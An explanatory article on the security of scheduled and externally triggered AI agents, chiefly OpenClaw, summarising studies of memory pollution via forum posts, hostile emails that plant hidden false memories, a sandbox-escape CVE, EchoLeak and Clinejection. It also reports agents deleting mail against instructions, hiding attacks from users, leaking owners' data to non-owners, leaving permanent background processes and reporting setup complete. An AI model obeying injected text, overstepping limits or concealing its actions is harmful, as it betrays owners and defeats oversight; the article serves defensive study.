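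A reviewer who approves an agent can't see the emails it will read later. Glean recognises this and advises creators to avoid feeds such as the inbox unless they are confident in the company's spam and malware filters. That advice would rule out the 7 a.m. summary for many people, and the exception is weak because these filters look for junk and malicious files, not for politely worded instructions to a language model. Changes made after the review can also bypass it. Glean pauses users' schedules if someone adds a required input to an agent, but if someone changes the event that triggers it, active schedules continue under the new trigger without being reactivated.

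### Failures without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, said her OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She said the inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to make room, and that it lost her instruction when it did.

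Yue had started the run herself and was watching it, so scheduling didn't cause the failure, but it shows why an instruction such as "ask me first" is a poor replacement for an approval prompt. The instruction is part of the model's context, where it can be dropped or overridden by other text. An approval prompt that the gateway enforces doesn't depend on what is in the model's context. Yue also had a chance to intervene, though late. If the same run had started at 3 a.m. with nobody watching, it could have continued until it ran out of email or reached a time limit.

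Scheduled jobs can also fail less noticeably, by running at the wrong time. If a computer sleeps through a scheduled task, Claude Code's desktop app runs the task once when the computer wakes, to make up for the most recent run missed in the past seven days. A task meant for 9 a.m. can therefore run at 11 p.m., which is harmless for a summary but not for a job that messages customers or restarts a server. Anthropic suggests writing the acceptable hours into the prompt, which again relies on the model to follow the limit. OpenClaw also catches up on missed jobs by default, but its `cron.skipMissedJobs` setting can make it skip recurring runs missed while the gateway was offline.

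Rerunning an interrupted job can repeat its effects. If the gateway crashes after a job has sent three of five invoices, a second run might send those three again. OpenClaw records attempts to send messages so that recovery doesn't blindly resend them, but it warns that this protection doesn't extend to every command, script or tool. A second run may still charge a card or create a calendar entry again.

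A job can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code marks a cloud run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the model couldn't do the work, so the user has to open the transcript to check. OpenClaw creates new jobs already enabled because its scheduler reports an enabled job that keeps failing, whereas a job waiting for final confirmation could go unnoticed forever. This is a sensible way to keep useful jobs from being forgotten, but a mistaken job also starts running immediately.

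### Limits on time, turns and damage

Scheduled jobs need automatic limits when nobody is there to stop them. OpenClaw ends an isolated agent job after 60 minutes, unless the owner sets a different limit, and ends a command after ten minutes. If a recurring job fails repeatedly, OpenClaw increases the wait before the next run from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, and switches the job off after ten consecutive failures. These rules stop jobs that hang or crash, but they don't stop a harmful job that runs normally, such as one that forwards invoices to a stranger, because each run finishes without an error.

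Springdrift limits how much work a run can do. Its main process hands tasks to specialist agents, each with a maximum number of turns. A turn is one call to the model and any resulting tool calls. By default, the planner gets five turns, the email agent gets six and the coding agent gets ten. Agents can delegate only three levels deep, which prevents an endless chain of delegation. Brady's 23-day test with a single operator shows that the system can run under these limits, but it doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

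Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so the number of turns is an uneven measure of cost. A few turns over long documents can use more tokens than many short turns. Springdrift records the tokens used in each cycle and shows the main agent how many each active helper has used. A hard limit on tokens would also cap the bill from a job that loops all night.

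Neither kind of limit does much to restrict damage, since a single tool call can empty a mailbox. Glean recommends a more direct approach, which is to cap the number of items a job may change in each run. With a cap of 20, a faulty cleanup job deletes 20 emails before it stops, and the owner can restore them in the morning.

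## Heartbeats that share the user's main conversation

A heartbeat runs inside the owner's main chat by default. The model sees what the owner and the agent have been discussing, and whatever it reads during the heartbeat joins the history it sees when the owner next sends a message. An isolated scheduled job starts with an empty history, and what it reads normally stays out of the owner's chat. By late November 2026 OpenClaw had turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, but they still ran in the main chat by default. The research on heartbeats predates this change.

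### One heartbeat, step by step

According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, heartbeats run every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. When a heartbeat is due, the gateway skips the run if it falls outside the hours the owner has set, if another job is running, or if the checklist file, `HEARTBEAT.md`, contains only headings and blank lines. If the file doesn't exist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to check.

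The gateway then sends its standing prompt as an ordinary user message, with instructions to follow the checklist strictly and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. On the laptop, the model reads the new messages and opens the calendar. The results, including text from senders the owner has never heard of, go into the main session's history.

If something needs attention, the model writes an alert. Otherwise it returns `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and the gateway discards this acknowledgement along with up to 300 characters of accompanying text. If the model adds "I saved the supplier's new bank details" to the acknowledgement, the owner never sees it. The web chat hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements, although the stored transcript may still contain them. In July, even alerts weren't sent to any chat app until the owner chose a destination.

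A heartbeat also has the main session's privileges. Scheduled jobs can have their own tool lists, but the heartbeat settings had no option for one. In the sandbox mode that leaves the main session on the host, heartbeats also run on the host.

Sharing the session is useful because the heartbeat can see what the owner has said. If the owner mentions at noon that the three o'clock meeting is off, the heartbeat won't send a reminder at half past two. Other products also do this. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a Hermes command that runs a repeated prompt in the current conversation, whereas each scheduled Hermes job gets a fresh session. OpenAI offers "thread automations" in Codex for work that should keep a conversation's context.

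Sharing the main conversation is also expensive, because each run may send the whole conversation to the model. OpenClaw estimated this at about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run in a fresh session. To save money, it suggested using a cheaper model for heartbeats, such as one with only about a billion parameters. This conflicts with its advice to use the strongest available model for any agent with tools, since a heartbeat can read strangers' mail while it has access to all of the owner's tools. The cheaper model may also stay in place after the heartbeat and answer the owner's next message.

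### How a forum post becomes a memory

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether something an agent reads during a heartbeat can change its later advice. They ran the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents browsed MissClaw, a private copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and vote.

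The planted posts made false claims, and other accounts agreed with them. The posts contained no instructions to the agent, so this was not prompt injection. Three recommended software versions with known security holes, three favoured the riskier of two invented financial services, and three praised academic papers that do not exist.

The researchers traced how a post can affect an agent's behaviour through its memory. When the agent reads a post during a heartbeat, the post enters the session's context and can affect any answer the agent gives in that session. If the agent then writes a claim from the post into its memory files, later sessions load it as something the agent knows, usually without the source. An owner who had asked the agent to look something up would probably have received a link and could have judged the source.

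The researchers measured the effect within a session by asking a relevant question straight after the heartbeat. They gave five agents different personalities and counted how often each acted on the false claim. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed, the boldest agent was wrong in 61% of cases and the most sceptical in 17%, with an average of about 47% across the five. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's authority, which helps attackers, because opening several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator. Giving the agents web search lowered the average only to about 44%, partly because they didn't always use it.

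The researchers then tested whether the claim survived into a new session. After the heartbeat and some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent, more or less explicitly, to save what it had learned. In one version, the heartbeat went directly to the false post. In a more realistic version, the agent browsed a growing feed that began with 20 posts, one false, while OpenClaw trimmed old material from the context as usual. The table gives the results without web search.

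| What the user asked the agent to save | Directed to the post: saved | Directed to the post: later misled | Mixed feed: saved | Mixed feed: later misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Anything interesting", in passing | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
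| Useful findings from a review of the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The high figures in the bottom row depend on an unusually thorough request and a heartbeat that had only one post to read. With a casual request and a mixed feed, the agent gave bad advice in 4.4% of runs. Five agents and nine false claims make 45 combinations, so 4.4% is probably two runs. Web search reduced the 75.6% to 42.2%, a larger improvement than it made within a session.

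Agents saved false claims only when the user asked them to save something. The user doesn't know everything they are saving, because they ask the agent to remember the day's work and the session also contains a forum post they never saw.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the same tests with isolated heartbeats, or with posts that the owner had asked the agent to read, so their experiment shows that the route exists but not how much safer a separate session would be. OpenClaw later began removing silent heartbeat turns from the transcript, which should weaken the effect within a session. The researchers argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and the owner's conversation share a context, but they did not repeat their measurements after this change.

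### Email that plants a false memory

The same group then studied deliberate attacks by email in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They placed one hostile message among harmless ones in a test inbox to try to make the agent write a false fact or preference into its memory. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

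The 56 test cases ran in the background, where a timer started the run, and in the foreground, where a user asked the agent to check the mail. All three agents in the table used GPT-5.4.

| Agent | Full success, background | Full success, foreground | Reply gave nothing away, background | Reply gave nothing away, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 87.5% | 75.0% | 100% | 82.1% |
| NanoClaw | 80.4% | 78.6% | 100% | 92.9% |
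| Hermes Agent | 82.1% | 51.8% | 100% | 58.9% |

OpenClaw stored the false memory almost equally often in both modes, in 96% of background runs and 95% of foreground runs. The background attacks succeeded more often because the agent's visible output never revealed them, so the user had no chance to notice. An agent built with Anthropic's software and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the memory more often in the background, in 73% of runs compared with 52% in the foreground.

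NanoClaw runs agents in containers, yet the attack still succeeded in about four out of five cases. A container can block access to the owner's tax folder, but it must let the agent write to its own memory, which the agent needs to do its job. The container therefore limits what a misled agent can reach on the machine, but it doesn't stop misleading content in memory from affecting the advice the agent later gives the owner.

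These rates are for a capable attacker, because the researchers trained a model to write the hostile emails. Five simpler, handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4. Of 200 candidate memories, the researchers kept the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when inserted directly, then used 52 for training and 56 for testing. The last step of the attack was therefore more likely to work than with an arbitrary false memory. Every hostile email also started in the inbox, so the rates don't include the effect of spam filters. A specialised detector missed about 92% of the attack emails.

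### When inheritance itself was the flaw

In both studies, the heartbeat had only the access that OpenClaw's design gave it. OSV's *CVE-2026-41329* (2026) describes a run gaining access that the design was supposed to deny. An attacker could escape OpenClaw's sandbox by combining "heartbeat context inheritance" with manipulation of the `senderIsOwner` parameter.

The public record does not give the exact steps. The parameter's name suggests that OpenClaw uses it to check whether a request comes from the owner, so a confined run could probably be treated as the owner because of the context it inherited through a heartbeat. The record classifies the flaw as incorrect use of a privileged function. The attacker needed limited access beforehand, and certain conditions had to hold, but the owner did not have to click or approve anything.

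OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.31. It affected every earlier release, including the first beta of 2026.3.31. Under OpenClaw's rules, the flaw counts as a vulnerability because it bypassed the sandbox. The owners it affected were those who had chosen to confine their agents. If a run can gain another session's privileges after it starts, the limits set for its entry point no longer hold.

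### The checklist as a standing instruction

Changing a heartbeat's checklist, like changing a stored job, affects every later run. Until the migration, `HEARTBEAT.md` was an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, which the agent could edit if the owner asked. OpenClaw also suggested adding a line to the heartbeat prompt telling the model it could replace a stale checklist by itself. If a hostile email led the model to add a line to the checklist, each later heartbeat would receive that line with an instruction to follow it strictly.

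Checklists can also cause harm without an attacker. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) used an automated search to find harmless-looking agent configurations that led to dangerous actions. The search could rewrite the heartbeat checklist, the agent's personality, its memory and its notes about the user, but it could not request the harmful action directly or hide instructions in the files. The agent ran on Gemma 4 31B and used simulated tools.

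The researchers tested 473 popular skills and 1,590 harmful actions. In 39.2% of cases, they found a configuration that produced the harmful action, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one such configuration. In one example, an agent with a skill for controlling speakers raised the volume to an unsafe level. A separate model rated only 8.2% of the successful configurations as malicious in themselves.

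The 39.2% figure measures how often a search of up to 125 configurations found a dangerous one, not how often an owner would write one by accident. It also combines heartbeats with tasks that a simulated user gave the agent directly. Nöther and colleagues report that scheduled tasks led to unconfirmed actions more often than direct instructions did. This may be partly because the simulated user could answer questions and refuse permission in the direct tasks, while in heartbeat mode the agent could send messages but had no such user to respond.

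Agents sometimes interpret an ambiguous instruction in the most extreme way. A checklist line such as "keep the inbox tidy" might lead one agent to archive newsletters and another to delete a year of mail. Nobody is there to correct the agent during a heartbeat, so it may repeat the mistake every half hour.

### What each remedy costs

Zhang and colleagues proposed several remedies for heartbeats, including isolated sessions and greater visibility, but did not test them. Their results and OpenClaw's settings still show which part of the problem each remedy could address.

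An isolated session keeps what the agent reads during a heartbeat out of the owner's conversation. In the forum experiment, the false claim reached long-term memory because the owner asked the agent to save a session that contained it. With an isolated heartbeat, the post would not have been in that session. But an isolated heartbeat also runs without the context of the main conversation. If the owner cancelled the three o'clock meeting there, the agent can't take that into account during the heartbeat unless it wrote the change down somewhere the new session can read. Isolation also doesn't restrict the agent's tools, so a hostile email can still make the agent write a false memory during the heartbeat. That memory can affect other sessions because they all load the same memory files, and the email study measured its effects in a separate session.

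Read-only tools block that direct write, because a heartbeat that can read mail and the calendar but can't edit files or run commands can't change the agent's memory or checklist. It also can't add a meeting to the calendar or record that it has already reported an email, so the owner may receive the same alert several times. If the session is still shared, read-only tools don't block the forum route, because the agent saves the false claim later, while handling a request from the owner with the tools it ordinarily has for such requests. Blocking both routes requires both an isolated session and read-only tools. The alert can still contain a false claim, but the owner will see it.

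A shorter context mainly saves money. OpenClaw's `lightContext` setting gave the heartbeat its checklist but left out the other workspace files that a session normally loads. This means the model has less private information in its context when it reads a stranger's email. It also removes the file of behavioural instructions, where the owner may have written a rule such as "never save anything from an unknown sender". Without isolation, the setting doesn't stop new material from entering the main session. Automatic trimming can't replace isolation either, because some false claims in the mixed-feed test survived it.

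Visible logs restore some of the owner's chance of noticing an attack. In foreground tests, Zhang and colleagues had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The share of attacks that fully succeeded and stayed hidden fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 51.8% to 3.6% on Hermes. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, so the owner would have had to read the report and delete the memory. Even when asked for this report, the agent still concealed the attack in a quarter of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

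The researchers did not try this in the background, where the gateway may discard the reply anyway. A gateway log of tool calls would be more reliable than a summary from a model that may have been misled. But if a heartbeat reported every check, most owners would soon stop reading the reports. Notifying them only when a heartbeat changes a memory file would keep most heartbeats silent.

### What changed when heartbeats became jobs

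OpenClaw made the change in stages. Some checklists contained a block of tasks that each had their own interval. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, version 2026.8.1 replaced these blocks with ordinary jobs. The jobs still ran in the main session, and the general heartbeat continued.

By late November 2026, OpenClaw had retired the separate heartbeat as well. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the command `openclaw doctor --fix` converts an existing heartbeat into a job with its own schedule, prompt and run history. On a new installation, setup creates one enabled job called "Proactive check". It runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval, waits until the agent is idle, and sends its results to the owner's direct messages.

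By default, heartbeats still run in the agent's main conversation, so what they read can still end up beside the owner's requests. Upgrading does not isolate existing heartbeats either, because the upgrade command is meant to preserve how each one worked.

Owners do gain more control, because they can inspect the job's past runs, and if they delete it, OpenClaw does not create it again at the next restart. Sending results directly to the owner also avoids a risk in the old "last contact" setting, which could send them to a group chat if the conversation had moved there. Because the check is an ordinary job, it should also be able to have a restricted tool list, though OpenClaw does not describe the default check as having one.

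OpenClaw has also moved the heartbeat checklist from `HEARTBEAT.md`, which it no longer reads when a check runs, to the job's "scratch", a private note in its database. Editing a leftover copy of the old file therefore no longer changes what the next check does. But the agent can update a job's scratch during that job's run, which is also when it reads strangers' mail. A hostile message may still be able to make the agent save an instruction for the next run, although the job can't access other jobs' scratch.

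Heartbeats share the main conversation unless the owner chooses a separate session. An isolated check starts with a fresh context. OpenClaw's middle option, `current`, runs outside the conversation but receives a limited part of its context, captured when the owner created the job. That context might include a project's background, but it would miss later updates, such as the cancellation of today's meeting.

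## Messages, email and webhooks from outside

An external channel lets someone other than the owner choose when the agent runs and write the text it starts from. A heartbeat, by contrast, starts on the owner's timer, and the agent then looks for text to read. The safety of an externally triggered run depends on admission (who may start it), authority (what it may do) and content (whose text the model reads).

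The group chat on the laptop shows why the first check doesn't settle the other two. The owner has approved both colleagues. One of them receives a supplier's email with new delivery dates, pastes it into the chat and asks the agent to update the calendar. She is honest, so the admission check has worked. But the model now reads the pasted email, which may contain text planted for an AI assistant by someone with access to the supplier's mailbox. The run also has whatever tools the owner left on, which in a default installation include a shell on the owner's account.

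| Check | Main OpenClaw controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Direct-message policy, group allowlist, mention rule, webhook token | Mostly closed |
| Authority | Tool policy, sandbox, command approval | Mostly open |
| Content | Filter on quoted text, labels on outside text | Filter off, labels on |

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* separates who can trigger the agent from what text reaches the model. The `contextVisibility` setting governs supplementary text, such as quoted messages and earlier posts in a thread. By default the model receives all of it, even text from people who aren't allowed to start a run. The stricter `allowlist` value drops text from people who are not on the list. If a colleague used the chat app's reply button to quote a stranger's message, this value would remove the quoted text. It would probably not remove a supplier's email that she pasted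 into her own message, because the app records her as the author.

### Pairing codes for unknown senders

When a stranger sends a direct message to a default OpenClaw installation, the gateway usually holds back the message and replies with a code, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*. The code has eight characters, leaves out look-alikes such as the letter O and zero, and expires after an hour. The owner finds the request on the gateway's control page or at the command line, then approves or dismisses it.

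Each channel account can have three requests waiting, and OpenClaw ignores any more until a place is free. The cap stops strangers from flooding the owner with requests, but three strangers can also fill every place and keep a colleague out for an hour.

A pairing code ties the approval to one chat account. It doesn't prove who is using that account, so a careful owner would phone the person the sender claims to be and ask them to read out the code. Approval covers direct messages only and doesn't let the sender trigger the agent in groups. If the owner dismisses a request, the same person can ask again later.

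The first approval can grant much more than permission to message the agent. OpenClaw recognises a "command owner", who can update the software, restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands from chat. If nobody has that role yet, approving a sender at the command line automatically gives that sender the role, whereas the control page makes this a separate choice. Someone who installs the agent and first approves a colleague at the command line can therefore make the colleague its administrator, perhaps without realising it. Later approvals never add owners, and the setup wizard can register the intended owner beforehand.

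Owners can replace pairing with one of three other policies. `allowlist` blocks unknown senders without offering a code, and `disabled` ignores all direct messages. `open` lets anyone message the agent, but only if the owner also adds `*`, meaning everybody, to the list of permitted senders. Requiring two settings makes it harder to open the agent to the public by accident.

An admission check also has to be implemented correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, which links the agent to Apple's iMessage. When the list of permitted senders was empty, a faulty allowlist check made the pairing and allowlist restrictions ineffective, so remote attackers could message the agent directly. Under fail-safe defaults, an empty list should admit nobody.

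### Group allowlists and mentions

In a group, OpenClaw first checks whether the group and the sender are allowed, and only then whether the message mentions the agent. By default, OpenClaw blocks group senders until the owner lists them, and the agent replies only when somebody mentions it. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't let an unlisted sender bypass the allowlist.

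The mention rule mainly prevents accidental runs, such as one started by the two colleagues discussing lunch. It offers little protection against anyone already on the list, who only has to type the agent's name. It also doesn't stop the model from reading messages that don't mention the agent. An older version of OpenClaw's group documentation describes the gateway storing them "for context only", so the model could read a remark from Monday when somebody mentions the agent on Tuesday.

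On WhatsApp and similar apps, the agent uses the owner's account, so it can see any group the owner belongs to. The group allowlist keeps it from answering in groups the owner hasn't listed, such as a family chat. OpenClaw advises owners to decide who can trigger the agent based on who is in the group. It considers letting any member do so normal in a private room of trusted people, and recommends sender lists or mention rules where strangers can join or post.

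### Where the defaults are wider

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the product's defaults conservative. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat channels use pairing, and groups need an allowlist. OpenClaw tells owners who keep these defaults that they are "in good shape", which is fair as a description of the limits on who can reach the agent, but not of the limits on what their messages can make it do.

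OpenClaw documents two kinds of exception. Its container images make the gateway reachable from outside the container by default, so the owner has to add authentication. A few workspace channels trust everyone in the workspace.

ClickClack is a self-hosted team chat service. According to OpenClaw's *ClickClack*, its default list of permitted senders is `*`, and group messages don't need to mention the agent, so any human member can start a run by posting. The agent ignores posts by other bots, but an older ClickClack server may not label authors as human or bot, in which case the wildcard can admit bots too. An owner who learned OpenClaw's rules on WhatsApp could easily assume, wrongly, that they also apply to ClickClack.

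The ClickClack connection can also give each agent session its own discussion channel. People there talk to a side session, which can reach only its attached main session. OpenClaw enforces this limit with a check outside the model and describes the model's written instructions as guidance only. But people in the discussion can ask the side session to pass instructions to the main session, so a workspace member may still be able to steer a session with more tools.

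Anthropic's defaults differ between its products. Claude Tag puts Claude in Slack, and by default anyone in a channel can address it once someone has added the app there. Claude may also answer a message that doesn't mention it if it judges a reply worthwhile. A single setting can restrict use to members of the customer's Claude organisation. The open default suits a company that controls who joins its Slack, but it is riskier in a channel shared with clients.

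Claude Code's channels feature, which Anthropic released as a research preview in March 2026, was closer to OpenClaw's pairing. It passes messages from apps such as Telegram into a session already open on the user's machine. The Telegram and Discord connections used a pairing code to build a list of permitted senders and dropped messages from everyone else. By default, the session's permission prompts stayed on for admitted messages, so an action that needed approval still waited for it. OpenClaw shows no approval prompts for admitted messages unless the owner has turned them on.

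### Webhook tokens

A program that posts to a webhook can't answer a pairing request, so it has to present a secret token. According to OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks*, the feature is off by default. Once the owner turns it on, each request must carry the token in a header, which is separate from the web address. OpenClaw rejects tokens in the address, where server logs and browser histories tend to preserve them. After 20 failed attempts in a minute, OpenClaw temporarily refuses further wrong guesses from that client, even if the client is on the same machine as OpenClaw.

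The webhook token should differ from the gateway's password, because a service that only has to announce new mail shouldn't have access to the whole gateway. If an owner reuses the password, OpenClaw still starts, but it logs a warning and its security audit reports the reuse as critical.

The token grants entry without identifying an individual sender. The gateway can't distinguish between the people and services that hold it, and a service that holds it may be passing on text from somebody else. For example, OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes two tokens, one that Google's notification service presents to a small watcher program and one that the watcher presents to OpenClaw. Both can be valid for a notice about an email from a stranger. The tokens establish only that the notice came through the expected route, and anyone who knows the owner's address can write the email itself.

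The service can use either of two built-in actions. An "agent" request starts a run in a fresh session, with labels that mark the message as outside text. A "wake" request adds a line to the agent's main session as a trusted notification, without those labels. OpenClaw tells owners to use wake requests only for short notices that they control. If a developer puts an email's subject line into a wake notice to make it more helpful, strangers can write unlabelled text into the owner's main conversation.

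Owners can also write a small program that turns incoming data into one of these requests. The program runs as trusted code inside the gateway, so a mistake in it can affect the gateway even if the agent that receives the result is in a sandbox.

OpenClaw's built-in Gmail setup starts a separate session for each message, but runs the default agent unless the owner names another. On the laptop, the default agent has access to the shell and the tax folder. OpenClaw recommends sending untrusted mail to a dedicated reader agent instead, but the setup command doesn't create one.

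The `deliver: false` option stops the gateway from announcing a successful result, but an agent with a messaging tool can still send messages during the run.

### Everyone admitted shares the agent's authority

Under OpenClaw's rule, everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools, including members of a group chat. If a colleague in the chat asks for the contents of the owner's tax folder, only a refusal by the model can prevent the disclosure, unless the owner has set narrower rules.

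The rule suits people who trust one another completely, but a user can easily have good reason to approve someone they don't trust that much. Most people would let a colleague ask the agent about meeting dates but wouldn't want to give that colleague control of their laptop, and pairing doesn't let them allow one without the other.

OpenClaw distinguishes the owner from other people for its own administrative commands, so a colleague without owner rights can't use the chat command that changes the configuration. But she could ask the model in plain English to edit the configuration file, which it can do through an unsandboxed shell. Restricting the command helps prevent accidental changes, but it can't stop deliberate ones by someone who can use all the agent's tools.

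Separate sessions don't change this. The gateway uses a session key to identify which conversation history to load. By default, OpenClaw sends all direct messages to the main session, so that an owner can switch from phone to laptop and continue the same conversation. A colleague who messages the agent privately joins that conversation too, and the model may draw on what the owner wrote there earlier.

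An owner can give each sender a separate history with the `per-channel-peer` setting, which OpenClaw's security audit recommends when it detects several people sending direct messages. Each new message then loads only its sender's history, but the session key still doesn't restrict which files the run may open.

Even if histories are kept separate, an unsandboxed agent with the session tools can by default list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, according to OpenClaw's trust model. OpenClaw's ClickClack documentation instead gives a narrower setting, `tree`, as the default, so an owner who relies on this limit should set it explicitly. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages to other chats and apps by default, so a request in the project group could lead to a message to the owner's family.

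### What agents did for people who weren't their owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., February 2026) is the most detailed public record of what happens when people other than the owner can talk to such an agent. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All had email accounts, unrestricted shell access and no limits on their tools, and some could run commands with full administrator rights.

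The agents did most of what non-owners asked, unless a request looked openly harmful. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and disclosed file contents, even when the request served no purpose for the owner. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was short and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which were unrelated to the researcher. When he asked for the text as well, Ash supplied the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

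In another test, researchers planted invented personal details in an owner's mailbox. The agent refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The agent seems to have considered how sensitive the request sounded without checking what the reply would contain. A tool policy that blocked non-owners' requests from accessing the mailbox would have prevented both requests from going through.

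Some requests damaged the owner's systems. A non-owner who had emailed a secret to the agent Ash pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the non-owner's approval it reset its local email setup. This cut off its access to the mailbox but left the message on the provider's server. In a separate test, one researcher stopped the email server working by sending about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the agents didn't warn their owner.

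Requests from non-owners could also have effects that outlasted the conversation. When a non-owner asked Ash to watch a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that setup was complete. Two agents told to respond to each other kept talking for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's own estimate for a single heartbeat in a long main conversation. The background programs matter more, because one message from a non-owner left permanent processes running on the owner's machine.

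An agent called Ash named a researcher in a public post without consent, then apologized. The researcher used the apology to extract larger and larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered whenever someone addressed it again. It had no way to block incoming messages. A gateway avoids this problem if it drops a sender's messages before they reach the model.

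The agents didn't always comply. One refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but gave away the owner's private email address. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's, the agent detected the impostor in the existing channel. The study still lists identity spoofing among the vulnerabilities it found. Each Discord account has an ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and an allowlist can check that ID without relying on the model to identify the speaker.

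These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often. The participants were specialists looking for weaknesses, and the paper presents selected cases rather than a random sample of requests. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, because different people attacked different agents in different ways. For example, both email disclosures came from agents that used Kimi, but the researchers didn't run the same conversations against Claude.

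The set-up was also safer than an ordinary installation in one way and more exposed in another. Virtual machines protected the researchers' own computers, a protection that someone running an agent directly on a laptop would lack. But the researchers deliberately gave many people access to the agents, whereas default pairing would have blocked direct messages from unknown senders. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens once a sender is admitted than of how hard it is to be admitted.

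### An email and a public issue

EchoLeak is the best-known case in which an email reached a privileged assistant. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail and company documents.

The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company, which the recipient didn't have to open. If they later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material. It searched with the employee's own access, so the attacker's text arrived in the same context as internal files and messages. That text could then cause Copilot to include private information in its answer in a form that sent it to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection, but the researchers' email got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers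 had nothing to install, and it said no customers were affected.

No admission check failed in EchoLeak. The employee was entitled to ask the question, and the mail system was supposed to accept email from outside. The employee started that run and was present for it, but a scheduled inbox summary at 7 a.m. combines outside text with an employee's access in the same way, with nobody there to see the answer.

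The repository case involved Cline, an open-source coding agent whose developers used Claude Code to sort new issues (public bug reports and requests) in their GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow put its title into the model's prompt. Anthropic's GitHub integration normally responds only to people with write access to the repository. Cline's developers had opened it to everyone, which is understandable for a tool meant to answer the public, and had also let the agent run shell commands.

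In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed an attack he named Clinejection, in which a planted issue title could make Cline's issue-sorting agent run commands. The sorting job didn't hold the keys Cline used to publish its software, but it shared a cache of build files with the nightly release job, which did. An attacker could therefore use a public issue to tamper with the shared files and compromise a trusted release.

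Cline removed the AI sorting workflow soon after the disclosure but failed to revoke one exposed publishing key. On 17 February, somebody used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. This version stayed available for about eight hours.

Anthropic's default would have kept an outsider's issue from starting the agent. It would not have helped if a developer with write access had asked Claude to look at the same issue, because the outsider's words would have reached the agent through an approved person, like the supplier's email in the group chat. To limit the damage in that case, Cline would have had to remove the agent's shell access or stop the two jobs from sharing files. The exposed key had to be revoked separately, because closing an entry point doesn't invalidate leaked credentials.

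### Labels on outside text

Approved routes carry text from strangers, so many agents label that text for the model. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes how the gateway puts markers around outside text and adds a note that the source is external. On some routes, the gateway also adds a longer security notice. The model was trained on enough similar text that it is less likely to follow instructions inside the markers.

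OpenClaw also removes certain special character sequences from outside text. Language models use these sequences to mark where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins. Some self-hosted systems would treat a copy in an email as genuine, so a sender could make part of the email look like a message from the owner or the system. Removing the sequences prevents this, but it has no effect on an email that asks in ordinary English for the last ten invoices.

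Labels change how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action, but not what happens if it does. *A*, *T*, *S* and *C* in the earlier formula stay the same, and so does the run's effective access. OpenClaw warns that its labels don't remove tools or access to files, and don't replace allowlists, approvals or a sandbox.

The figures OpenClaw cites for model resistance come from a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. In an unattended run nobody is reading the reply, so an attacker often has no need to hide anything, and the relevant success rate could be higher.

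Low rates also add up when attempts cost almost nothing. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeded would be

*1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy. But an attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. OpenClaw itself cites success rates above 80% against advanced defences once attackers adapt to them.

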